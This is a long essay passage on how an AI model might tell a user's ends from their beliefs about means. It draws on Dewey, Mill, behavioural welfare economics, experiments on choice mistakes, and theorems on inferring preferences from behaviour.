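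A critic could reply that the walker's ends never changed. She wanted to reach the lake and she wanted not to get hurt, and the ditch only forced her to choose. (The next section discusses whether anyone else can say that a person has chosen wrongly between their own ends.) Dewey partly agrees, accepting that at any given moment a person has to hold some things dear without examining them, or nothing would guide their deliberation. But he adds that the person may examine those things later, perhaps because of how this choice turns out.

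He also denies that people have settled weights before they deliberate. In another of the entry's examples, a man has always bought cheap, durable suits and cared little about style. Now he needs a suit for interviews that could lead to a much better-paid job. He may decide that style matters more this time because he has to make an impression, or that durability matters less because he will wear the suit once. He formed his old priorities for other occasions, so they don't determine how he should weigh these qualities now.

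The example is convincing for tastes but less so for commitments. Someone who would stop putting family first as soon as it became difficult hardly put it first to begin with, because saying that something comes first partly means that one will make sacrifices for it. For most of what people ask assistants about, though, Dewey's description seems accurate. An assistant that objects to the stylish suit because the man said an hour ago that durability mattered is holding him to an end he has sensibly revised.

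If people revise their ends when they learn what they would have to risk or give up, as Dewey argues, then correcting their facts about this is one of the main ways of changing their ends. An assistant therefore can't claim to have left a user's ends alone just because it only corrected facts. Dewey would see nothing wrong with changing ends in this way, since he thinks this is how people learn what is worth wanting. A weak paternalist can agree, provided that the user draws the conclusion. On that view, the assistant may tell the walker that the log is narrow, but it must leave her to judge whether the lake is still worth reaching.

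Commentators disagree about how far Dewey meant to go. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, reports that some deny Dewey had any notion of intrinsic value. On the encyclopedia's more moderate account, Dewey thought that whether a person values something in itself or as an instrument depends on how they regard it at the time. A person can admire a finely balanced tool for its own sake while still using it.

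### Means that turn into ends

Mill describes how such a change can become permanent. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*, he says that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. But people come to associate it with everything it buys, and many end up wanting it for itself. Their desire to possess it is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and keeps growing as the desires that money used to serve fade. Mill concludes that money has then stopped being a means to happiness and become a "principal ingredient" in the person's idea of it. He thinks something similar happens with fame, power and virtue, although he approves of the change in the case of virtue.

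G. E. Moore attacked this passage in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asks whether the coins themselves are supposed to be part of a pleasant feeling. Moore says Mill has "broken down the distinction between means and ends" on which Mill's own theory rests, because he confuses what people desire with what is desirable. The criticism damages Mill's proof that happiness is the only thing worth wanting, but not his observation about misers, which requires only that people can come to want money for itself. Moore is right that whether money is worth wanting for itself is a separate question.

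An assistant may find it hard to tell when a means has become an end. Suppose a user who has enough saved to live on for years writes, "Financial security comes first for me, so I work every weekend." If they want the money for the security it buys, the assistant can usefully tell them that they already have it. If earning has become an end, that information is irrelevant, and an assistant that keeps returning to it is disputing the user's end while believing that it is correcting a mistake about means. The user may not know which is true, because the change happens gradually and a person can go on giving the old reason long after it has stopped explaining what they do.

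Some habits are neither means nor ends. Mill points out that we sometimes keep doing something we no longer desire for itself, or desire it only because we are used to willing it. Dewey makes a similar point about customs. People may have started avoiding a food because a disaster once followed a meal of it and they concluded that the gods were angry. Their descendants may still avoid it after everyone has forgotten why. An assistant then has no belief about means to dispute. It may have no considered end to defer to either, though a descendant may well decide, if asked, that they want to keep the custom.

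### Would you still want it?

Mill's remark that money would be indifferent to us "if it were not a means to anything else" suggests a test, which is to ask whether the speaker would still want their choice if it did nothing for the value they give as the reason for it. If not, they want it only as a means, and evidence about whether it works should matter to them. If they would want it less, such evidence bears on part of their reason. If they would want it just as much, the stated reason does not contribute to their wanting it.

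Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) proposes, as a first attempt, that a state of affairs is dear to someone if they would be pleased to imagine it fully and vividly. Fehige sees that this lets in too much. Mary, for example, may be thrilled by a piece of news only because it will lead to something else she cares about. The obvious way to exclude such cases is to ask whether she would still be thrilled if it led to nothing else she cares about, and a theory of ends needs something like this test.

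The table applies the test to seven everyday statements. The answers are those a typical speaker would probably give, but a particular speaker might well answer differently.

| Statement | Would they still want it if it did not serve the value? | Outcome | What evidence can bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Health matters most to me, so I am doing a ten-day juice fast." | Probably not | Splits | What the fast does to the body |
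| "I want my savings to be safe, so I keep them all in cash." | Probably not | Splits | What inflation does to cash |
| "I care about the climate, so I don't eat meat." | Perhaps, for the animals' sake or so as not to take part | Partly splits | How much difference the diet makes to emissions |
| "Family comes first for me, so I'm taking a better-paid job far away." | Less keenly | Partly splits | How much of the extra pay will be left |
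| "Financial security comes first for me, so I work every weekend." | Less keenly, or just as much if earning has become an end | Partly splits | Whether their savings are already enough |
| "My faith matters most to me, so I am fasting this month." | They can't separate the two | Does not split | Safety, but not whether the fast "works" |
| "I want to make something of my life, so I'm leaving my job." | They can't say yet | Does not split | Very little, until they say what would count |

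The religious fast shows the test's most serious weakness. If an assistant asks this user whether they would still fast if fasting had nothing to do with their faith, they may well say no. By the rule above, the fast is then only a means, and the assistant should go on to ask whether it works. But the user sees keeping the fast as part of being faithful, not as a cause of it. A part depends on the whole as much as a means depends on its end, so the test doesn't distinguish the two. A better follow-up is to ask what would persuade the user that the fast wasn't working. The juice-faster could name something, such as feeling weaker or getting a bad blood test, whereas the religious user would probably find the question strange, because for them the fast isn't separate from the end.

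The end in "I want to make something of my life" is vague. Even the user hasn't decided what it includes, so no one can judge whether leaving the job would serve it. The user can settle this by thinking about what they want, and an assistant may help by suggesting possibilities. But if the assistant assumes one possibility, such as earning more, without saying so, and then explains that leaving is a poor way to achieve it, it has specified the end for the user.

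When a statement splits only partly into an end and a means, a yes-or-no question is too blunt, because the answer is a matter of degree. An assistant might do better to ask the parent whether they would still take the job if it paid only slightly more. It would still have to trust the answer, and the person who works every weekend may sincerely say that they would stop if they had enough, when they already have enough. Fehige lists other things that distort such answers. A bad mood can spoil the thought of something a person cares about, as can the belief that it is out of reach, and the thought of living in a comfortable flat no longer gives any pleasure after years of living in one. His remedy is to ask how the person would react in a cool hour, sober and undistracted. An assistant can't stipulate those conditions as a philosopher can, so it has to work with whatever state the user is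 in.

A "yes" doesn't settle much either. The saver may still want to keep the cash after hearing about inflation, because seeing the money in the account helps them sleep. In that case they want the cash for a further end they hadn't mentioned, and the assistant would have to ask the same question about that end. Researchers have built interview methods on repeating "why does that matter?" in this way, but the repetition leads back up to Sunstein's broadest description. If the assistant finally asked whether the juice-faster would still want to be healthy if health did nothing to make their life go well, they could reasonably answer that being healthy is part of what they mean by a life that goes well.

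## When a person's ends conflict, who can say the choice is a mistake?

Dewey's walker gave up the lake because she might fall into the ditch, so she traded one thing she wanted for another. Most disputed choices are like this. Suppose a user writes, "I care about my health, but I'm not giving up wine with dinner." The choice works against the end they named, but an assistant can't conclude from this that they are making a mistake. They presumably also care about pleasure, or about the friends who come to dinner, and the wine serves those ends. Research on alcohol can show roughly how much the wine harms their health. Whether that is too much depends on how they weigh health against their other ends, which they haven't said.

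### What a list of ends leaves out

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes preferences as total comparative evaluations. A preference is comparative because it ranks one thing above another, and total because it takes into account everything that matters to the person about the two. In ordinary speech, someone who ranks wines by taste alone has a preference among them. In Hausman's sense, they prefer one bottle to another only when they have also considered the price, the headache and anything else they care about, so they have nothing left to weigh before choosing.

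To call the wine a mistake, an assistant would have to know something about the user's preferences in this sense. "Health matters to me" and "pleasure matters to me" are true of almost everyone and are compatible with both drinking and not drinking. The choice would be mistaken if, for example, this user would rather have a slightly longer life without wine than a slightly shorter one with it.

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes Sarah Masters, who buys a car and turns down a $75 package of safety features that includes a rear-view camera. He thinks it at least plausible that she is making a mistake, perhaps because she lacks information or is too optimistic about her driving. If so, she has misjudged the risk of an accident, and someone could show her the figures. But if she knows the risk and would rather keep the $75, her concern for safety does not show that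 the choice is a mistake, because she also cares about money.

### Two readings of "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which seems to leave the weighing of conflicting ends to the chooser. But the economist Robert Sugden (2016) finds two possible readings of their approach. It may appeal to latent preferences, meaning what people would choose with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of self-control", as Thaler and Sunstein suggested in a 2003 article. Or it may appeal to preferences that people already have, such as a wish to drink less or save more.

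Existing preferences often conflict, although they seem a safer basis than speculation about an imaginary person. The wine drinker may say on Monday morning that they would like to cut down, then open a bottle on Friday evening. It is unclear which reflects their own judgment. Monday's statement seems more considered, but they may only be repeating what they know other people expect them to say about alcohol.

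Latent preferences would settle the conflict if we could assume that a perfectly rational version of the user would choose what the user wanted on Monday. They would also help a government that has to make one rule for everybody, because if much of the variety in people's choices comes from error, people might want much the same things without those errors.

But an improved self may be too much of a stranger to speak for the actual person. The philosopher Connie Rosati and others have raised this worry, which Ben-Moshe also faced about the "ideal self". A paternalist who serves a stranger's preferences is again overriding the actual person's ends. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also thinks that the case for nudging relies on too narrow an idea of rationality, so some of the "errors" to be removed may not be errors. Even a sympathetic improved self can be a poor guide. A person with unlimited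 self-control could keep a case of wine in the kitchen and drink one glass a week, which tells us very little about whether the actual user should keep a case there.

### Is there a true weighting to find?

Defenders of latent preferences can admit that these preferences are hard to discover. They hold that there is a correct answer about how the wine drinker would weigh health against pleasure, and that we can estimate it from what well-informed people choose. A more damaging objection is that many trade-offs have no such answer.

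Thaler and Sunstein partly concede this in the 2003 article, where they accept that defaults, wording and starting points influence people's choices so strongly that the meaning of "preferences" becomes unclear. An experiment by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) illustrates the problem. Many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize. But when asked what they would sell each bet for, many of the same people put a higher price on the bet with the large prize. Neither question is obviously the right way to find out which bet they prefer.

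The philosopher Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013), replies that much of this vagueness is about means. "We know where we want to go," she writes, but we are unsure how to get there, so irrelevant influences can sway us. She is right about some choices. An employee who accepts whatever pension contribution the form suggests may be certain they want a comfortable old age but have no idea how much they need to save for it.

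But the same employee also wants to enjoy the next thirty years. They can be certain of both ends without having decided how much of one to give up for the other, and ordinary life rarely makes them decide. People choose whether to drink a bottle tonight. They hardly ever choose between health and pleasure as such, and they can usually have some of each. How much of each they end up with depends a good deal on which choices they happen to face. The ends themselves are also vague. Someone may sincerely say that freedom matters more to them than companionship, yet be unable to say whether a weekly phone call counts as companionship. If Dewey was right that people find out what is worth wanting as they go along, this vagueness is hardly a defect.

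A latent preference can't be more definite than the person it comes from. To work out what the wine drinker would want with perfect information and self-control, we have to start from what they want now. Starting from Monday's attitude may lead to a contented abstainer, and starting from Friday's may lead to a contented drinker. Both could have all the facts right and keep to their plans without effort. Anyone who insists that one of them must be the real person is assuming a hidden weighting without giving evidence for it.

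The objection is convincing for close trade-offs but less so for lopsided ones. There may be no fact about whether this user prefers two glasses of wine a week to four, even if they would clearly give up wine to avoid liver failure. Some people have also decided how to weigh their ends, and on Moran's account others can form a weighting by thinking the question over.

The philosopher Danny Scoccia argues that nudging in practice imposes ends, and the missing weightings suggest why it might. A government that sets a default savings rate picks a balance between the present and the future. Some employees would pick a different balance and others have none, so the balance is the official's. Defenders of nudging can answer that anyone may opt out, but people without a settled view, like the patient Thomas, are the least likely to do so. Advice tailored to each person, as in proposals for AI "choice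 engines", could account for differences between people but could not discover a weighting that someone doesn't have.

### Mistakes that don't depend on the weights

Bernard Williams describes a person who wants gin and is about to drink from a glass that he believes contains gin but that contains petrol. We don't need to know how he weighs pleasure against health to see that he is making a mistake, because he would not knowingly choose the petrol.

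In a 2016 article, the economist B. Douglas Bernheim gives a general account of such cases. He accepts that people often construct their preferences on the spot and may have no "true" ones underneath. He still thinks we can identify a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstands what the options lead to, which he calls a characterization failure, and would consistently choose another available option if they understood correctly. Suppose the wine drinker falsely believes that a glass a night protects the heart. Drinking it is a mistake if they would stop on learning the truth, but not if they would drink it anyway.

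*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) formally models a person choosing an action *x* from a set of options *X*. Given the information *I*, each action has a probability distribution over consequences, *F*(· | *x*, *I*), and a function *u* ranks these distributions by what the person cares about. The best choice is the *x* that maximizes *u*(*F*(· | *x*, *I*)). Characterization failure occurs when the person is wrong about the options or their consequences, and so has some other *X* or *F* in mind. Optimization failure occurs when the person understands these but can't work out which option ranks highest. There could also be judgment failure, in which the person ranks the consequences by some function *v* that differs from their real objectives, *u*.

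The wine drinker's weighting of health against pleasure is part of *u*. Bernheim and colleagues can define an error there, but, like Le Grand and New, they doubt that anyone could prove one. They note that people who allege such an error often have in mind a consequence that the chooser overlooked. In that case the error is a characterization failure, and an adviser can point out the consequence.

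Sunstein thinks Bernheim shields people's ends too much from criticism. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma prefers apples to pears but picks a red box containing a pear over a yellow box containing an apple. Bernheim holds that she is wrong about the box, but that nobody could show she is wrong to prefer apples, since a critic would only be offering a different opinion about what makes a good life. Sunstein replies that she probably prefers apples because she expects them to taste better or do her more good, and that she could be mistaken about either. How far to trace a preference back to further ends is the level-of-description problem again. He adds that some choices make a life go worse on any reasonable view, for instance when someone dies early and gets too little in return.

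He therefore proposes a presumption that people are the best judges of their own well-being if they are adequately informed and "sufficiently free of behavioral biases", and he would let regulators rebut it on grounds of welfare. His point about predictions is good, and it is compatible with Bernheim's account, because a prediction about what one will enjoy is a belief about consequences. The clause about biases is more troublesome. An adviser who says that the wine drinker suffers from "present bias" may only mean that the drinker gives tonight more weight than the adviser would. If the drinker misunderstands nothing, the adviser is judging their weighting without giving any evidence against it.

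The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021), building on Bernheim, sets "a high burden of proof" for claims of mistake. Without clear evidence of a characterization failure, she would presume that people's choices are a good guide to what best serves their desires overall. Bernheim and colleagues likewise consider it worse to call a sound choice a mistake than to miss a real mistake, especially when the finding would justify overruling someone. An assistant that mentions a fact doesn't overrule anyone, so it can reasonably ask the wine drinker whether they know how alcohol affects sleep, even with very little evidence that they don't. It would need much more evidence to tell them that they have chosen wrongly.

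This caution lets many bad choices go unnoticed. Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. Some of the tasks involved no risk and had one objectively best answer. In these tasks, failing a comprehension check was a reliable sign of poor choices, but the check missed a substantial share of them. The researchers also asked people how confident they were, but low confidence often didn't mean that people thought they had chosen badly. Some were unsure whether their gamble would pay off, and others found the options nearly equal. So a user who writes "I'm not sure about this" has not admitted to a mistake.

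### Harm that only adds up

Salty snacks are a harder case for the narrow position. One bowl of crisps makes almost no difference to anyone's heart. A person who knows this and enjoys crisps has a good reason to eat a bowl tonight, and the same reason tomorrow. After thirty years they may have a risk of heart attack that they would gladly have given up crisps to avoid, even though they didn't misunderstand anything on any evening.

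Thoma's presumption helps little here because it relies on what people choose, and this person has never chosen between thirty years of eating crisps, with the added risk, and thirty years without the crisps or the risk. They have only made thousands of small choices, and the harm from each was too small to count.

A defender of the narrow position could say that the person misdescribes the options. If eating tonight's bowl makes tomorrow's more likely, they may have overlooked that consequence. This is a fair point about people who don't realise they are forming a habit, but others know it and still find each bowl worth eating. If they are making a mistake, it is in the series of choices rather than in any single one.

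An assistant can put the missing choice to the user by explaining roughly what a bowl most evenings does to the risk over thirty years and asking whether they would accept that exchange. Some people would, and their answer deserves more weight than the assistant's guess. But it isn't final, because someone answering at thirty-five is deciding for the older self who would have the heart condition. Someone who signs up for an inadequate pension similarly commits a future self who can't object. Sunstein's example of the smoker raises the same question of which self to side with. Choosing the older self doesn't settle it because, as the philosopher Jason Hanna points out, older doesn't necessarily mean wiser.

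Governments can avoid the question by promoting what John Rawls called primary goods, such as income and liberty, which are useful to people whatever their plans. Some would include health, and that could justify a policy on salt for a population even if nobody could say whether the policy was best for a particular resident. An assistant talking to one person can't use this argument to show that eating the crisps is a mistake for them.

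### Asking people whether they made a mistake

One can show people a conflict in what they have said and done and see which side they abandon, instead of judging their choices from outside. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They counted a choice as a mistake if it broke a rule the person wanted to follow and the person would not stand by the choice after understanding the conflict.

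They first showed participants six rules that decision theorists treat as basic to rational choice. One was transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose between lotteries for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision might determine their pay. To check whether participants would accept any rule they were offered, the researchers also offered the reverse of each rule, such as one that would choose C over A. Participants adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

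Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, chosen to tempt them into breaking the rules. Wanting to follow a rule evidently did not help people follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In the last stage, each participant saw the rules they had adopted next to the choices that broke them, with a neutrally worded explanation. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and changed nothing 37% of the time. In the remaining 3%, they did both or made changes that still broke the rule. When people resolved a conflict, they kept the rule and changed their choices about four times in five. With the reversed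 rules, they did so only 36% of the time.

Correction rates varied widely by rule. Under one rule, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is no longer available. Participants corrected 78% of the choices that broke this rule. Under another, people should choose one lottery over a second if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. This was the most popular rule, but participants corrected only 29% of the choices that broke it.

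Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. They found that people corrected their choices significantly more often for a rule than for its reversed version in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about removing C. They repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using just the rule about removing C, and found the same pattern with lower correction rates, 21% for the rule and 7% for its reverse. They suspect that some of the other rules are too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. Some of their null results are weak evidence, though, because so few people had adopted the reversed rules that there was little to compare with.

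Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the rules look too good by presenting them beside absurd, reversed versions. They left out the reversed rules, let all participants revise all their decisions, and used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the better one offers a 42% chance of €9 and the other only 38%. The same random number decides both lotteries, and for 20 of the 100 possible numbers the worse lottery pays €30 while the better one pays nothing. A person who dreads the regret of missing the €30 might knowingly choose the worse lottery.

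With these changes, about 40% to 83% of the 237 participants in the main analysis initially adopted each rule. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly interpret, about 70% were intentional, meaning that the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. The other 30% were mistakes that people corrected while endorsing the rule.

Some people recognise their own mistakes when they see that their choices conflict with a rule, but how many do so depends on the rule and on how researchers present it. People may also change a choice without recognising it as a mistake. In an online follow-up by Nielsen and Rehbeck with 500 people and a single, rather complex rule, participants with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.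 Some of the people who changed their choices may have been trusting the rule over their own judgment.

None of the six rules concerns how much anything should matter. A person who always chooses wine over health satisfies transitivity as well as one who never does, so the experiments can't show that either has the wrong weighting. They do support putting the two conflicting things side by side and asking the user which should give way, as with the juice-faster's mountain race. The wine drinker may prefer to leave both as they are, and that choice would be hard to interpret. In the laboratory, participants left 31% of contradictions alone at their first opportunity to revise a given rule and 40% at their last. The difference could be chance, but Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that people were getting tired of the questions.

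## Can ends and beliefs be told apart from what a person does?

A single action fits many combinations of ends and beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a supermarket shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Similarly, the juice-faster may want the fast itself, or may want to be healthy and wrongly believe the fast will help.

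Economists and computer scientists have worked on this puzzle since at least the 1990s. In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program observes what people do and tries to infer what they want. Researchers distinguish reward from value. The reward of a state is how good it is in itself, and its value is how good it is once we count everything we expect to follow from it. Being vaccinated against flu has little or no reward but may have a high value. This distinction corresponds closely to the one between ends and means, so a program that could infer people's rewards from their behaviour could tell their ends from their beliefs about means.

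### What a means is worth

Suppose Miriam has a flu jab. A program that assumes people do whatever they find rewarding might conclude that she likes being vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx objects that this gets her psychology wrong and also keeps the program from inferring that she would rather not have flu. A ranking of her preferences would not help much. It would show that she likes being vaccinated and likes being free of flu, but not that she wants one for the sake of the other. He proposes a formula that keeps this information:

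*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ)

*V*(*o*) is the total worth of an outcome *o* to a person, *r*(*o*) is its worth in itself, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the other outcomes that the person thinks it will affect. The simple version of Impact is:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*)*P*(*x* | *o*) + *V*(¬*x*)*P*(¬*x* | *o*)] − [*V*(*x*)*P*(*x* | ¬*o*) + *V*(¬*x*)*P*(¬*x* | ¬*o*)]

*P*(*x* | *o*) is the probability of *x* if *o* happens, and ¬ means "not". The first bracket is how well Miriam expects to do, as far as flu is concerned, if she has the jab. The second is how well she expects to do without it, so the difference is what the jab adds. If she were already immune, the jab would add nothing and be worth nothing to her, however much she dreaded flu. (Strictly, the probabilities should concern what the jab would cause. People who buy juicers may be healthier than average,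 but that doesn't mean that buying one would make anybody healthier.)

The probabilities are the person's own and may be wrong, so a false belief changes *V*, the total worth of the choice, but not *r*, its worth in itself.

Suppose Nina, who is considering the juice fast, values good health at 10 and poor health at 0. She thinks she has a 0.6 chance of good health if she eats normally and a 0.9 chance if she fasts. By her estimate, the fast adds 10 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.6 = 3. She gets nothing else out of it, so she decides to fast. But if the true chance of good health with the fast is 0.55, the fast really adds 10 × 0.55 − 10 × 0.6 = −0.5, a small loss. If Nina learns this and believes it, she should eat normally.

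Omar has the same beliefs and cares about his health just as much, but he also values the ten-day fast as a spiritual practice, which is worth 2 to him in itself. Before he hears the evidence, the fast is worth 2 + 3 = 5 to him. Afterwards it is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so he still has good reason to fast, even though he now knows it is slightly bad for his health.

| | Worth in itself | Expected effect on health | Total | Choice |
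|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nina, before the correction** | 0 | +3 | 3 | Fasts |
| **Nina, after it** | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Eats normally |
| **Omar, before the correction** | 2 | +3 | 5 | Fasts |
| **Omar, after it** | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Fasts |

### Correction as a test

Nina and Omar choose alike until someone corrects them, so their responses to the correction give evidence about their ends that their original choices didn't. This is related to asking people whether they would still want the choice if it did nothing for the value they named, except that Nina and Omar face that situation instead of imagining it.

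The test gives only a lower limit. If Omar accepts the figure of 0.55 and carries on, an assistant can infer that he gets more than 0.5 from the fast apart from its effect on his health, but not that he gets 2. A mild correction may reveal nothing, because the test distinguishes people like Omar and Nina only when the true chance is low enough to turn the expected benefit into a loss. If the true chance were 0.65, the fast would still add 0.5 to Nina's prospects, and both of them would go ahead.

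Economics has a similar result. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of attempts to infer preferences from behaviour over time, reports a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observers can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Correcting someone's belief about juice doesn't change what juice does to anybody. But people act on their beliefs, so correcting a belief should help an observer infer their rewards in much the same way as changing the environment.

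The inference also works in the other direction, from known ends to beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025). Researchers can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so with some further assumptions they can infer from the directions of the serves how the server thinks each serve affects the chance of winning. An assistant reasons the same way when it infers the juice-faster's unstated belief from the end and the choice they name.

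Researchers often make the problem solvable by assuming what economists call rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption gives the wrong answer for Nina. If she knew that the fast would lower her chance of good health to 0.55 and fasted anyway, she would have to be getting something else worth more than 0.5 from it. An observer who assumed that she knew the facts would conclude that she likes fasting, which she doesn't. In general, anyone who assumes that people are well informed will misread their factual errors as ends.

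De Font-Reaulx ends with a person who smokes only because he wrongly thinks the risk is negligible. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help him do what he wants or what he would want if his beliefs were accurate. An AI that could only watch him would have to pick one, but an assistant that can talk to him could tell him the risk and see whether he keeps smoking.

A person's response may still be hard to interpret. If Nina hears the evidence and fasts anyway, she may, like Omar, value the fast in itself. She may only half believe the assistant and lower her estimate from 0.9 to 0.7, in which case the fast still adds 1. Or the fast may serve another end she hasn't mentioned, such as keeping a promise to a friend who is fasting too, which would be another *x* in the formula. An assistant that takes her persistence as proof that she values fasting for itself ignores the other two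 explanations.

Researchers who run information experiments deal with part of this problem by measuring beliefs as well as behaviour. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes a chain in which researchers give people information, the information changes what they believe, and the belief changes what they do. Some studies compare people who receive different information, or people who receive information with people who don't. Others compare the same person before and after receiving it. An assistant's correction resembles a before-and-after study with one participant, except that the assistant usually doesn't find out whether the belief changed. It could ask Nina whether she now expects the fast to improve her health. If she says yes, they still disagree about what juice does, and if she says no and fasts anyway, she wants something else from it.

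She might not answer accurately, though, because people tend to report beliefs that lean towards what they hope for, even when researchers pay them to be truthful. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that these people usually have a stake in the outcome, which makes it hard to tell whether they hold the rosy belief or only report it. One of its examples is a woman who has to estimate how likely her husband is to recover from Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), researchers who want to identify someone's beliefs completely need much richer data than choices, or must assume that the person's preferences don't depend on how things turn out. A user who has told all their friends about the fast has a stake in its working, so a "yes" from them is weaker evidence than it looks.

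### Any end fits any behaviour

The correction test assumes that Nina and Omar act sensibly on their beliefs. Without some such assumption, we can infer nothing about people's ends from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this with a simple model in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person has a reward function *R*, which contains everything they want, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all their biases and mistakes. The result is their policy *π*, what they would do in every possible situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

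According to the theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. This is true because one planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. So even someone who could predict everything Nina will ever do could not rule out any account of what she wants.

This applies to the correction test too, because a policy covers every situation, including those in which an assistant has just explained the evidence about juice. If Nina hears the evidence and stops drinking juice, she may want to be healthy and be acting sensibly, or she may want to be ill and be so bad at getting what she wants that she reliably does the opposite. The second explanation is implausible, but nothing she does could refute it.

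Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any behaviour perfectly and explain none of it.

| Pair | What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*_π, 0) | Nothing | Behaves as they do regardless of what they want |
| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | To do exactly what they do at each moment | Always takes the most rewarding action |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | To do anything except what they do at each moment | Always takes the least rewarding action |

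The middle pair treats every choice as an end. On this account, Nina wants ten days on juice because that is what she chose, and she can't be mistaken about it. An assistant that never questions a user's choices behaves as if this account were true.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Any pair that fits Nina has to contain enough information to generate all her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each degenerate pair is that description plus a few short instructions, so it is close to the minimum length.

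A realistic account of Nina is probably longer, because it has to specify how much each of her biases distorts each kind of decision. For example, anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence what people will pay, and it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This step of the argument is plausible but unproven.

Simplicity doesn't help us choose between an account of a person and its reverse either. If we reverse both what a person wants and how they plan, the two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the description is barely longer. The account in which Nina wants to be healthy and plans sensibly is about as simple as the one in which she wants to be ill and plans incompetently.

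Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which neither account is absurd. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, and only two more tens in Bob's hand could beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand will win the money. If she wants the money, she called because the cards make it unlikely that Bob has the tens. But she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she called because his confidence convinced her that he has them. She makes the same move in both cases, although her ends and beliefs are opposite.

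We could learn which story is true by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, much as we learn about Nina by telling her what juice does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we could usually tell, but say that we already make a huge number of assumptions about other people when we interpret them this way. One is that Alice isn't trying to lose and failing.

Normative assumptions concern which ends people are likely to have and what counts as behaving roughly sensibly, and observation alone can't supply them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare them to the labels that people attach to examples when they train a program to recognise something. They think the full list would be far too complicated to write by hand. Some of their examples are trivial, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting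 insults is probably angry. Another, that moral values matter more than tastes, is far from trivial, because a program that relied on it would be deciding how people should weigh their own ends.

The theorem is less damaging to the juice-faster's case than it sounds. The correction test needs only the assumption that people usually do what they believe will serve their ends, and change their minds when they accept new evidence. We rely on this assumption whenever we talk to anyone. The assumption fails for people who act against their own judgment, like Dworkin's weak-willed smoker. He will keep smoking after the correction, and so will a smoker who thinks the pleasure is worth the risk, so the test can't distinguish them.

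### Can the user's own word settle it?

A user who writes "health matters most to me" seems to supply the missing assumption. If we believe them, they can't be indifferent to everything or secretly hoping to be ill. They have also told us which outcome the fast is supposed to affect.

But making a statement is also an action. The theorem covers typing a sentence as much as drinking juice, and a planner could turn a wish for illness into the words "health matters most to me". The sentence is evidence of the person's ends only if we also assume that people usually mean what they say, and no amount of data about users' statements could justify that assumption without assuming something else about users.

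Armstrong and Mindermann think we can't simply rely on people's assessments of themselves, because these are unstable. People give different answers about their own values depending on the order of the questions. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what it would be rational to choose in a well-known puzzle about lotteries, then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds. Gorman and Armstrong add that people often don't say what they really want.

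The instability of people's answers is a good reason not to treat a user's statement as a measurement of what they value. On Moran's account the statement is partly a decision, so someone who changes their answer after an argument may still be deciding. Instability is a bigger problem when the assistant asks the questions, because its choice of what to ask first can influence the answer.

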